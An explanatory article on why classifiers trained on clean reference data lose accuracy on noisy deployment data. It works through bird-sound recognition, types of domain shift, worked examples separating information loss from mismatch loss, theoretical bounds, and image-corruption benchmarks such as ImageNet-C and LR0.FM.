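# Why models trained on clean data lose accuracy on noisier data

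## What changes between clean training data and noisy use

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or a sound clip to a bird species. Developers usually build one from reference data, which people have collected and labelled with care. Deployment data, the inputs the classifier receives in actual use, is often blurred, distant, compressed or full of other sounds, and accuracy usually falls. Several things tend to change at once between the two settings, so comparing one clean score with one noisy score does not show how much each change affects accuracy.

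Bird recognition is a convenient example. Version 2.4 of BirdNET, a widely used open-source classifier, covers more than 6,500 bird species, according to *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*. Its developers trained it mainly on focal recordings, which people make by pointing a directional microphone at a bird they have heard. Volunteers upload many of these to Xeno-Canto, a public archive that held over 800,000 recordings when *Towards Deep Active Learning in Avian Bioacoustics* (2024) appeared.

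Ecologists then run the classifier on audio from unattended recorders. *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights* applied BirdNET to 152,376 hours of audio from such recorders, most of them in forests, in Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil. Each recorder hangs in one place and picks up sound from every direction. The sound that reaches it depends on the wind, the distance to the bird and how loudly the species sings. Winiarska, Szymański and Osiejuk (2024), in *Detection ranges of forest bird vocalisations*, also found that calls carried farther through pine forest than through beech, and that high-pitched calls faded sooner than low ones.

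Focal recordings have a high signal-to-noise ratio (the power of the wanted signal relative to the noise, in decibels). In forest soundscapes, the same call can be faint and distorted. Perry, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Studying domain shifts in bioacoustic recording style between focal and soundscape recordings* that models trained on focal recordings tend to do better on other focal recordings than on soundscapes. Most researchers in the field attribute this to the difference in recording style. Perry and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis and note that region, weather, local bird dialects and label quality can also differ. The task can differ too, since a focal recording usually calls for one species name and a soundscape may need several.

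### Training, testing and the shared distribution

A classifier h takes an input x, whose true class is y, and returns an answer h(x). Training means searching a set of candidate functions for the one with the smallest average loss on the training set, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. Developers then run the classifier on a test set kept out of training. The fraction of mistakes on that set estimates the error rate, which is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a new example.

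The estimate rests on an assumption: training examples, test examples and future inputs are all independent draws from one distribution. Under it, mathematicians can prove guarantees. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give a standard one. With n training examples and a finite set of |H| candidate classifiers, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

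√[ (log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that margin is about 3 percentage points. The proof only covers new inputs from the same distribution, though. If the inputs come from another one, the guarantee lapses, and a larger training set of the old kind does not bring it back.

A test set of focal recordings measures accuracy only on focal recordings. *Birds, bats and beyond* (2024), a review from Google DeepMind, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test performance and its usefulness in deployment. It recommends testing on annotated soundscapes, which are scarce because experts have to label them by hand.

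### Noise in the inputs and noise in the labels

"Noisy data" can refer to noise in the inputs or in the labels. Input noise is any degradation of the model's input, such as blur, low resolution, background sound or compression. It weakens the evidence for the recorded answer, though that answer may still be right. Label noise is a wrong answer recorded as correct, which can happen even when the input is clear. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

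Input noise can cause label noise, because people label from the same poor evidence. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which people are more likely to mislabel than a sharp one. Clean audio can also have wrong labels. Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *BirdSet* that a Xeno-Canto label usually applies to the whole file, so a five-second excerpt may be labeled with a species whose call it doesn't contain.

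The effect of wrong labels also depends on where they are in the dataset. In the training set, they can teach the classifier a worse rule, while in the test set they change its score without changing the classifier.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Domain shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the deployment data. Much of the literature calls it dataset shift. Let P(X, Y) be the joint distribution of inputs and classes. It factorises in two ways:

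P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) is the proportion of each class, P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each class for a given input. The common types of distribution shift differ in which of these change.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Kouw and Loog's example is a survey on whether a city is overpopulated, with all the interviews held on the main square. People from the crowded centre are over-represented, but the relationship between where people live and how they answer is the same as in the whole city. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues point out in the preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that such a shift would not harm a classifier with the correct P(Y | X). Real classifiers only approximate P(Y | X), and they do so worst where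 there were few training examples. If those inputs become common in use, errors that barely affected accuracy before start to lower it.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a recorder stands in a wood where goldcrests produce a fifth of all calls, but they make up only a tiny share of the training archive. The goldcrest calls sound the same as those in the archive but are a larger share of the data. Large label shifts are normal in bird data because the mix of species in the archive depends on recordists' habits. *Birds, bats and beyond* notes that rare species are relatively over-represented on Xeno-Canto, while several very common seabirds barely appear.

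Concept shift means that P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Kouw and Loog describe a model that predicts whether flu patients will go into remission or develop complications. If doctors later count more conditions as complications, identical patients get different labels. Unlabelled data can't reveal this change, so fixing the model requires some newly labelled cases.

Input noise does not fit neatly into any of these categories, and papers classify it differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) treats a damaged sensor or a change of lighting as covariate shift. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) has a separate category for inputs that have gone through an unknown distortion. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines concept shift more broadly, to include cases where the class mix stays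 the same but the inputs within each class change, which describes noise fairly well.

An invented example shows why the label "covariate shift" is often wrong. Two species, A and B, are equally common. In close-up recordings, a high trill is audible in 95% of A's clips and 5% of B's, so a clip without a trill is B with probability 95%. In the forest, the trill fades with distance and is audible in only 50% of A's clips, but still in 5% of B's. A clip without a trill is now B with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. P(Y | X) has therefore changed, whereas covariate shift assumes that it stays the same.

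In practice, covariate shift and label shift occur together. *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes major shifts of both kinds between the bird sound archive Xeno-Canto and soundscape recordings. In the soundscapes, noise and other animals obscure the calls, and each site has only some of the archive's species, in different proportions.

### Accuracy, false positives, AUC and calibration

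Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Clean accuracy refers to reference-quality inputs and noisy accuracy to degraded ones.

Many systems are detectors, which produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that the detector wrongly flags. If positives are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. A day of audio contains 17,280 five-second segments. If a species calls in 20 of them, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 173 false alarms against at most 20 correct ones. On a balanced test set with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same detector would raise about 10 false alarms against at most 1,000 correct ones, so a change in class mix alone can make most of its alarms false.

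AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a detector can fail in practice without its AUC falling. For example, if distance lowers every score by 0.3, the AUC doesn't change, but a call that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.4, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses it.

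Calibration is how well a classifier's scores work as probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated on a sample if, for every score α, a share α of the examples with that score are positive. For example, 80% of the clips that score 0.8 for a species should contain it. González and colleagues stress that the definition refers to a particular sample, and that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples with different class mixes. Input noise also breaks calibration. In the trill example, a classifier that learned "95% B" from close-up recordings would still give 95% in the forest, where B would be correct about 66% of the time.

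The size of a drop also depends on the arithmetic. Take two imaginary models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Noisy accuracy | 75% | 48% |
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 12 points |
| Relative drop | 17% | 20% |
| Error rate | 10% to 25% | 40% to 52% |

Model 2 is more robust by the absolute drop in accuracy, but Model 1 is more robust by the relative drop. The increase in errors again favors Model 2, whose errors multiply by only 1.3, compared with 2.5 for Model 1. Somebody choosing a model for the noisy setting would presumably still take Model 1, because its accuracy there is 75%, compared with 48% for Model 2. Saying that one model "degrades less" therefore means little without the models' accuracies on both clean and noisy data.

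### Four sources of a measured drop

Part of the extra error can be information loss, meaning that the noise removed evidence no classifier could recover. In the trill example, all of the extra error is information loss. The best rule in the close-up recordings is to answer A when there is a trill and B otherwise, which is wrong 5% of the time. In the forest, the same rule is wrong 27.5% of the time, and no other rule does better when the trill is the only evidence.

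Mismatch loss comes from a decision rule fitted to the wrong conditions. Suppose instead that the classifier measures the loudness of the trill and labels a recording A if it exceeds a cut-off suited to close-up recordings. In the forest every trill is quieter, but A's are still louder than B's. Loudness still distinguishes them, but the cut-off is now too high, so the classifier mistakes some A's for B's. A classifier fitted to forest recordings would use a lower cut-off and avoid these errors, so comparing the two classifiers can separate mismatch loss from information loss.

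Other conditions often change along with the noise. Recordings from a forest recorder differ from a volunteer's in species mix and location as well as sound quality, and any of these differences can change a model's score. The problem is more extreme underwater. *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (2026) covers ship detection with seabed and other underwater microphones, where the rate of contacts with ships varies more than 200-fold between deployments. Microphone models, background sound and the way sound travels plausibly differ too. Comparing scores from two such stations therefore can't show that noise caused the whole difference.

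Wrong labels in the test data can create an apparent drop in accuracy, or hide a real one, without any change in the classifier's answers. *Birds, bats and beyond* warns that annotators of soundscapes may miss or ignore faint calls. Suppose they overlook a faint call in each of ten segments. A classifier that detects six of these calls is scored as having made six false positives, while one that detects none is scored as correct on all ten segments.

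## Lost information and mismatched decision rules

A simple identity separates information loss from mismatch loss. Let h be a classifier trained on clean data, with error rate E_clean(h) on clean inputs and E_noisy(h) on noisy ones. Let B_noisy be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the noisy inputs. Then

E_noisy(h) − E_clean(h) = [B_noisy − E_clean(h)] + [E_noisy(h) − B_noisy]

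The second bracket is the mismatch loss, which is how much worse h does on noisy data than the best rule for that data. The first bracket equals the information loss only if h is the best possible rule for clean data. If h makes avoidable errors on clean data, the first bracket is smaller than the information loss by the amount of avoidable error.

*Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (Patrone and Kearsley, 2025) shows that noise can make a bad rule more accurate. In its example, measurements from one class lie between 0 and 0.6 or between 1 and 1.4, and those from the other class lie between 10 and 11. The rule has its threshold at 1, so it gets 40% of the first class wrong. A little noise moves some of the values just above 1 below the threshold. Almost nothing crosses the other way, because there are no values between 0.6 and 1. With noise of standard deviation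 0.1, the rule gets about 36% of the first class wrong. If the classes are equally common, its overall error falls from 20% to 18%. A threshold of 5 would make almost no mistakes with or without the noise, so the noise destroyed almost no information. The first bracket is therefore −20 points and the second is +18.

Adding noise to an input cannot improve the accuracy of the best possible rule. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that, for two classes, processing an input never lowers the best achievable error rate. They focus mainly on denoising, but the theorem also covers adding noise. Someone with the clean input could add the noise and then apply the best rule for noisy data, so the clean input is at least as useful.

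The theorem requires that the noise depend on the class only through the clean input. Recall bias breaks this condition because patients who know they are ill may remember more of their medical history than healthy people do. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, show that errors that differ between patients with and without a disease can make the two groups easier to tell apart.

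### One feature with added noise

Suppose two classes are equally common and the classifier sees a single number, x. In both classes, x is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, but the mean is +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The best rule is to label an example positive when x is above 0.

Let Q(t) be the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than t standard deviations above its mean. The threshold is 1/0.5 = 2 standard deviations from each class mean, so the error rate on clean data is Q(2) = 2.3%.

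Now add independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances of independent quantities add:

- new variance: 0.5² + 1² = 1.25
- new standard deviation: √1.25 = 1.118
- distance from each mean to the threshold: 1/1.118 = 0.894 standard deviations
- noisy error: Q(0.894) = 18.6%

The class means have not moved, and the two distributions still mirror each other around 0, so 0 is still the best threshold. All 16.3 points of extra error therefore come from lost information, and retraining on noisy data would not help.

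The damage from noise depends on its size relative to the classes' original spread. In this example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the error only to 2.5%, while a standard deviation of 2 would raise it to 31.4%. Patrone and Kearsley find the same limits in a similar case, where very small noise has essentially no effect and very large noise brings the error towards 50%, the error rate of guessing.

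### A fragile feature and a sturdy one

Now give the classifier two independent features, x₁ and x₂, again with means of +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The standard deviation is 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The best rule adds the features together, weighting each by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1/0.25² = 16 and 1/0.5² = 4, so the score is

s = 16x₁ + 4x₂

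and the rule answers "positive" when s is above 0. For positive examples on clean data:

- mean of s: 16 + 4 = 20
- variance of s: 16² × 0.25² + 4² × 0.5² = 16 + 4 = 20
- standard deviation of s: √20 = 4.47
- error: Q(20/4.47) = Q(4.47), or about 4 in a million

Negative examples give the same error by symmetry. Next, add noise of standard deviation 2 to x₁ only. Its variance rises from 0.0625 to 4.0625, and the old rule does much worse:

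- mean of s: still 20
- variance of s: 16² × 4.0625 + 4 = 1,044
- standard deviation of s: 32.3
- error: Q(20/32.3) = Q(0.619) = 26.8%

A rule fitted to the noisy data uses weights of 1/4.0625 = 0.246 and 4:

- mean of its score: 0.246 + 4 = 4.246
- variance of its score: 0.246² × 4.0625 + 4² × 0.25 = 4.246
- standard deviation of its score: 2.06
- error: Q(4.246/2.06) = Q(2.06) = 2.0%

So the information loss is 2.0 points and the mismatch loss is 24.8 points. Almost all the extra error comes from the old weights, which still make x₁ count four times as much as x₂ although x₁ is now much less reliable.

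Other weights give different trade-offs:

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Clean error | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 4 (best for clean data) | 0.0004% | 26.8% |
| 4 and 4 | 0.02% | 16.8% |
| 1 and 4 | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.246 and 4 (best for noisy data) | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 0 and 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A clean test set may not show how much a classifier relies on a fragile cue. The rules in the first two rows would probably both make no mistakes on 1,000 clean examples, but their error rates on noisy data differ by 10 points. Training on clean data also gives no reason to prefer the more robust rule, because x₁ is the better feature in that data.

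In this example, the refitted rule makes about 17 mistakes per 1,000 clean inputs, while the original makes almost none. But if more than about 6% of the deployment inputs are noisy, the refitted rule makes fewer mistakes overall.

The mismatch arises because the noise affects the features unequally. If it had multiplied both variances by the same factor, the best weights would still be in the ratio 16 to 4, with no mismatch loss. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a related effect in models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they added noise with the same covariance as the images, the models' clean accuracy predicted their noisy accuracy well, with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). With noise of equal strength in every direction, R² was only 0.44. This would be expected if models with similar clean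 accuracy differ in how much they rely on features with little natural variation, although the experiment did not measure that reliance directly.

### Estimating the split from trained models

With real data, nobody knows the best possible error rate. A practical substitute is the error rate of a second classifier trained on labelled noisy data. If that training set is small, the second classifier will make many more errors than the best possible rule, so this method will overestimate information loss and underestimate mismatch loss.

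We can estimate the size of this bias with a formula from Turgeman and Tirer. If two normally distributed classes have 1,000 features and the best possible rule separates them with 2.3% error, a classifier that estimates the class means from 50 examples per class has an error of about 14.4%. With 5,000 examples per class, the error falls to about 2.4%. Someone with only the small training set could mistake about 12 percentage points of avoidable error for information loss.

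The same formula explains why denoising can help a trained classifier even though it cannot add information. Suppose a processing step reduces the 1,000 features to 100 and keeps the classes as well separated as before. With 50 examples per class, the error falls from 14.4% to about 3.8%.

### Blur, contrast and fixed thresholds

Blur and low contrast can cause mismatch loss even without random noise. For example, a detector might find the largest brightness difference between neighbouring pixels and report an object if that difference exceeds 75. An object's outline has pixels of brightness 80 next to pixels of brightness 200, a difference of 120. Shading in the background gives a difference of 40.

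Halving the contrast reduces these differences to 60 and 20, so the detector misses the object. Now suppose instead that a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Across the outline, the row

80, 80, 80, 200, 200, 200

becomes

80, 80, 120, 160, 200, 200

and the largest difference is 40. For the shading it is about 13. A threshold of 30 would separate objects from shading in both the low-contrast picture and the blurred one. In the original picture, though, it would report the shading as an object.

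The resulting error can be very large even when AUC does not change. Suppose background scores average 40 and object scores average 120, both with a standard deviation of 20. A threshold of 80 gives an error of 2.3%. Halving the contrast halves every score, so the means become 20 and 60 and the standard deviation becomes 10. With the threshold still at 80, the detector misses 97.7% of objects. If half the images contain an object, the overall error is 48.9%, but lowering the threshold to 40 brings it back to 2.3%.

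All of this is mismatch loss, because doubling the contrast would recover the original image. If the camera also adds noise after the contrast has fallen, some information is lost permanently, because doubling the contrast would also double that noise. If the added noise had a standard deviation of 10 in the scores, it would raise the total standard deviation to √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 and the lowest possible error to Q(20/14.1) = 7.9%.

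*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) reports that a new scanner or a software update can change clinically important performance measures even for models whose AUC remains stable. In simulated clinical data, Luijken and colleagues found that adding a constant to every measurement left the AUC at 0.70 but made the model systematically overestimate patients' risk.

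*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses "measurement shift" to mean a change in the measuring system that a model can overcome by recovering the features it used before. The paper's method stores a summary of the features that a neural network extracts from clean data. It then adjusts the network on unlabelled degraded inputs until the features have a similar distribution again, leaving the final classification layer unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the method was generally more accurate than earlier methods that also worked without the original training data. Any accuracy it restores on the same degraded inputs must have been lost to mismatch, because adjusting the network cannot restore information missing from an image.

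### Why reweighting clean examples does not help

As in the trill example, input noise usually changes P(Y | X), so it is not pure covariate shift. In the one-feature example, the log-odds of the positive class (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the negative class) are 2x divided by the variance. At x = 0.5:

- clean data: log-odds of 2 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 4, or a 98% chance of "positive"
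- noisy data: log-odds of 2 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.8, or a 69% chance of "positive"

A noisy reading of 0.5 is weaker evidence than a clean one because the true value may be well below 0. Covariate shift can still hold when the noise leaves the class certain, as in a slightly blurred close-up photograph of a cat.

Luijken and colleagues observed the same change in simulations of a logistic regression model with one predictor. When the measurements were less precise in use than in training, but otherwise unchanged, average AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the median calibration slope was 0.38. A slope of 1 means that the predicted probabilities are about as spread out as they should be, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Refitting the model on the noisy measurements corrected the mismatch that had made the probabilities too extreme, which brought the slope back to 1. It did not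 restore the AUC, because the noisy measurements contain less information and refitting a model with one predictor does not change how it ranks patients.

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. During training, each clean example gets the weight

w(x) = P_noisy(x) / P_clean(x)

so that inputs which are common in deployment count for more. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, set out two assumptions that together make this kind of correction valid. One is covariate shift and the other is overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in training. They also note that no statistical test can confirm covariate shift.

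Noise violates the covariate-shift assumption that the probability of a label given x is the same in training and deployment. Reweighting the clean data doesn't correct this, because each example's weight depends only on x. At x = 0.5, positive and negative examples are multiplied by the same factor, so the training data there remain 98% positive, while the deployment data are 69% positive. In the two-feature example, the clean log-odds are 32x₁ + 8x₂ at every point, so the best rule for the reweighted data still has coefficients in the ratio 4 to 1. Its error on noisy inputs remains 26.8%, and more clean data would not lower it. Adding simulated noise to the training examples can help where reweighting fails, because it changes the inputs.

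Overlap also fails in practice. In the two-feature example, noise pushes x₁ above 5 in about 2.4% of positive examples. On clean data, 5 is 16 standard deviations above the positive mean, so no realistic training set would contain such a value. The problem is milder in the one-feature example, where a clean example at x = 3 would get a weight of about 270, and a few rare examples could dominate training.

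### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive a limit on deployment error that does not require P(Y | X) to stay the same. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Then for every classifier h in H,

E_noisy(h) ≤ E_clean(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The first term is the clean error, which developers can estimate from a labelled test set. The second term, half of d_HΔH, measures how much the clean and noisy inputs differ in ways that affect the classifiers in H. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on clean inputs and how often it disagrees on noisy inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of clean error and noisy error that a single classifier in H can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

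The proof takes three steps:

1. On noisy data, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. E_noisy(h) is therefore at most E_noisy(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on noisy data.
2. By the definition of d_HΔH, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on clean data plus ½ d_HΔH.
3. On clean data, h and h* can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most E_clean(h) + E_clean(h*).

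Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. The bound accounts for information loss through λ, since even h* cannot beat the best possible error on noisy data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that making the two sets of inputs look alike cannot ensure a low error if no classifier does well on both.

The two-feature example shows how loose the bound can be. Let H contain all linear rules on x₁ and x₂, for which λ is about 3.5%. The rules "x₁ is above −1.5" and "x₁ is above 1.5" disagree on 97.7% of clean inputs but only 49.1% of noisy ones, so ½ d_HΔH is at least 48 points. For the rule trained on clean data, the limit on noisy error is therefore above 50%, the error rate of random guessing, while its true noisy error is 26.8%. The rule that ignores x₁ has a noisy error of only 2.3%, but its limit is 2.3 points higher than the first rule's, so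 the bound ranks the two rules in the wrong order.

One reason is that d_HΔH depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, which may have little to do with the classifier in use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the bound becomes useless when classifiers in H can perfectly tell the two sets of inputs apart. This is probably common with input noise, since a neural network can easily learn to distinguish sharp images from heavily blurred ones.

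Estimating the divergence from data loosens the bound further. With m unlabelled inputs from each setting, Ben-David and colleagues add the term

4√[ (2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ]

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Linear rules on two features have a VC dimension of 3. Even for these, 10,000 inputs from each setting and 95% confidence add about 32 points. Neural networks usually have far larger VC dimensions. *ODD* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty of predicting performance from such bounds to the difficulty of estimating the divergence. Developers also cannot calculate λ without labelled deployment data, and if they had enough of that they could measure the noisy error directly.

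Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. They then tested four bounds on digit images and X-rays, in tasks that satisfied both covariate shift and overlap. At first, all four gave limits above 100% error. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to tighten the bounds, and the tightest one they could estimate used importance weighting. Noisy inputs would often violate the assumptions behind that result.

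Rosenfeld and Garg get a tighter limit by considering only the classifier in use. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on the original data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the critic disagrees only slightly even then, the error on the new data is probably low. The limit almost always held on their image benchmarks, and it remained informative when accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. It assumes that, from the original data to the new data, the classifier's disagreement with the true labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. Without some assumption of this kind, no method can put a limit on the error under an arbitrary shift.

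## Low-resolution and degraded images

Researchers can damage a photograph by a known amount without changing its subject or label. Comparing a model's accuracy on the original and damaged versions removes most other differences between reference and deployment data, so any fall in accuracy comes from the damage. The comparison does not show how much of the fall is information loss and how much is mismatch loss.

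### What each kind of damage removes

In a digital photograph, broad shapes appear as gradual changes in brightness across many pixels, while textures and sharp edges appear as rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Most kinds of damage affect textures and edges first.

Downsampling replaces each block of pixels with a single pixel. Reducing a picture from 224 × 224 pixels to 16 × 16 cuts the number of pixels from 50,176 to 256. The original can hold up to 112 pairs of light and dark stripes across its width, but the smaller version can hold only 8. Most networks need an input of fixed size, so software then enlarges the small picture. This fills the gaps with smooth transitions but doesn't restore the finer stripes.

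Blur averages each pixel with its surroundings. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, imitate an unfocused or moving camera with Gaussian blur, in which nearby pixels count for more than distant ones. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels, this blur keeps about 95% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 40 pixels, but only 0.7% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 4. Fine stripes that differed by 100 brightness levels would then differ by less than one. Someone who knew the exact blur could in principle amplify that difference again, but cameras round brightness to whole levels and add noise, so little of it can be recovered.

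Sensor noise adds a random amount to every pixel. If the amounts are independent and have a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels, they hide faint textures. The average of a 14 × 14 block is off by only about 2 levels, so large shapes remain visible. Salt-and-pepper noise, which simulates faulty sensors and transmission errors, replaces a random share of the pixels with black or white and leaves the rest unchanged.

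JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones with less precision. Strong compression drops many of the fine patterns and creates false edges where blocks meet.

### Early and late layers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and pass the tokens through layers that combine information from different patches. A common design uses 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. If the picture was shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels and then enlarged to fit this design, each patch contains the equivalent of 1.3 pixels of the shrunken picture instead of 256, so the first layers receive almost no edges or textures.

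*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of one such model at low resolution and at 224 × 224. The differences were largest in the first layers and smaller in the later ones. The model's wrong answers were often close to the truth. For example, it confused a vulture with a bald eagle. Apparently the later layers can still roughly identify the subject from colours and broad shapes.

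Coarse information isn't enough to tell apart classes that look alike. When Pathak and colleagues plotted the model's final features for photographs of 101 dishes, the features of different dishes overlapped at 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 pixels. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a related finding by Bao and colleagues about CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. As corruption gets worse, CLIP's features vary less both within classes and between them. As with halved contrast, rescaling the decision rule could correct this if both kinds of variation shrank by the same factor, but it couldn't fully correct it if the variation between classes shrank faster.

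### ImageNet-C

The best-known test of image corruption dates from 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
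- blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on its corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well models perform on corruptions they were not trained on.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the scoring method divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c, with E(s, c) as the error rate at severity s,

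CE(c) = [sum of the model's E(s, c) over the five severities] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. A score of 80 means that a model makes roughly 80% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 80% of images. A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing, so it measures only the increase in error due to corruption.

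| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images and 23% fewer on corrupted ones, but corruption raised ResNet-50's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness, apart from clean accuracy, had barely changed between the two. DenseNet-121 did worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones, so architecture had some effect on robustness separate from clean accuracy. Larger versions of the same design also did better on corrupted images.

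Some of the error on ImageNet-C is unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object, making classification impractical. In many real uses, a system could reduce the error by adjusting to a corruption it sees repeatedly, such as the constant blur from a dirty camera lens. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that the benchmark understates robustness because it treats every image as the model's first encounter with that corruption.

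Newer models still lose accuracy on degraded images. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C averaged 25.7%, with 55.0% for changes in brightness, 33.5% for JPEG compression, 24.1% for defocus blur and 13.0% for Gaussian noise. The paper's method, which adapts the model during use, raised the average to only 26.3%. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine common kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits lowered accuracy in applications that relied on the models' features.

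The strongest recent results come from models with much more training. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a 7-billion-parameter image model from Meta, compares several models by training a simple classifier on top of each one with clean ImageNet pictures:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
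| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |

The four models are within 2 points of each other on clean images, but their corruption scores range from 19.6 to 30.0. SigLIP 2 is second best on clean images but worst on corrupted ones.

### Accuracy by resolution in LR0.FM

Pixelation is one of 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Pathak and colleagues built a benchmark, LR0.FM, for low resolution alone. They tested 66 backbones (versions that differ in size, design or training data) from ten families of models that connect images with text, including CLIP, SigLIP, BLIP and EVA-CLIP. The benchmark's 15 datasets include ImageNet and four of its variants, as well as datasets of pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft, textures, scenes, human actions and satellite images.

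The models do zero-shot classification, meaning they are not trained on the dataset being tested. The software puts each class name into phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and converts the phrases into a list of numbers. It also converts the picture into a list of numbers, then chooses the class whose list matches best. For the low-resolution tests, Pathak and colleagues reduced each picture to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels a side, then enlarged it to the model's input size.

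One mid-sized model, EVA-B/16, had these average accuracies over the 15 datasets:

| Pixels a side | Share of pixels left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 100% | 69.6% |
| 128 | 33% | 68.8% |
| 64 | 8% | 65.2% |
| 32 | 2% | 53.5% |
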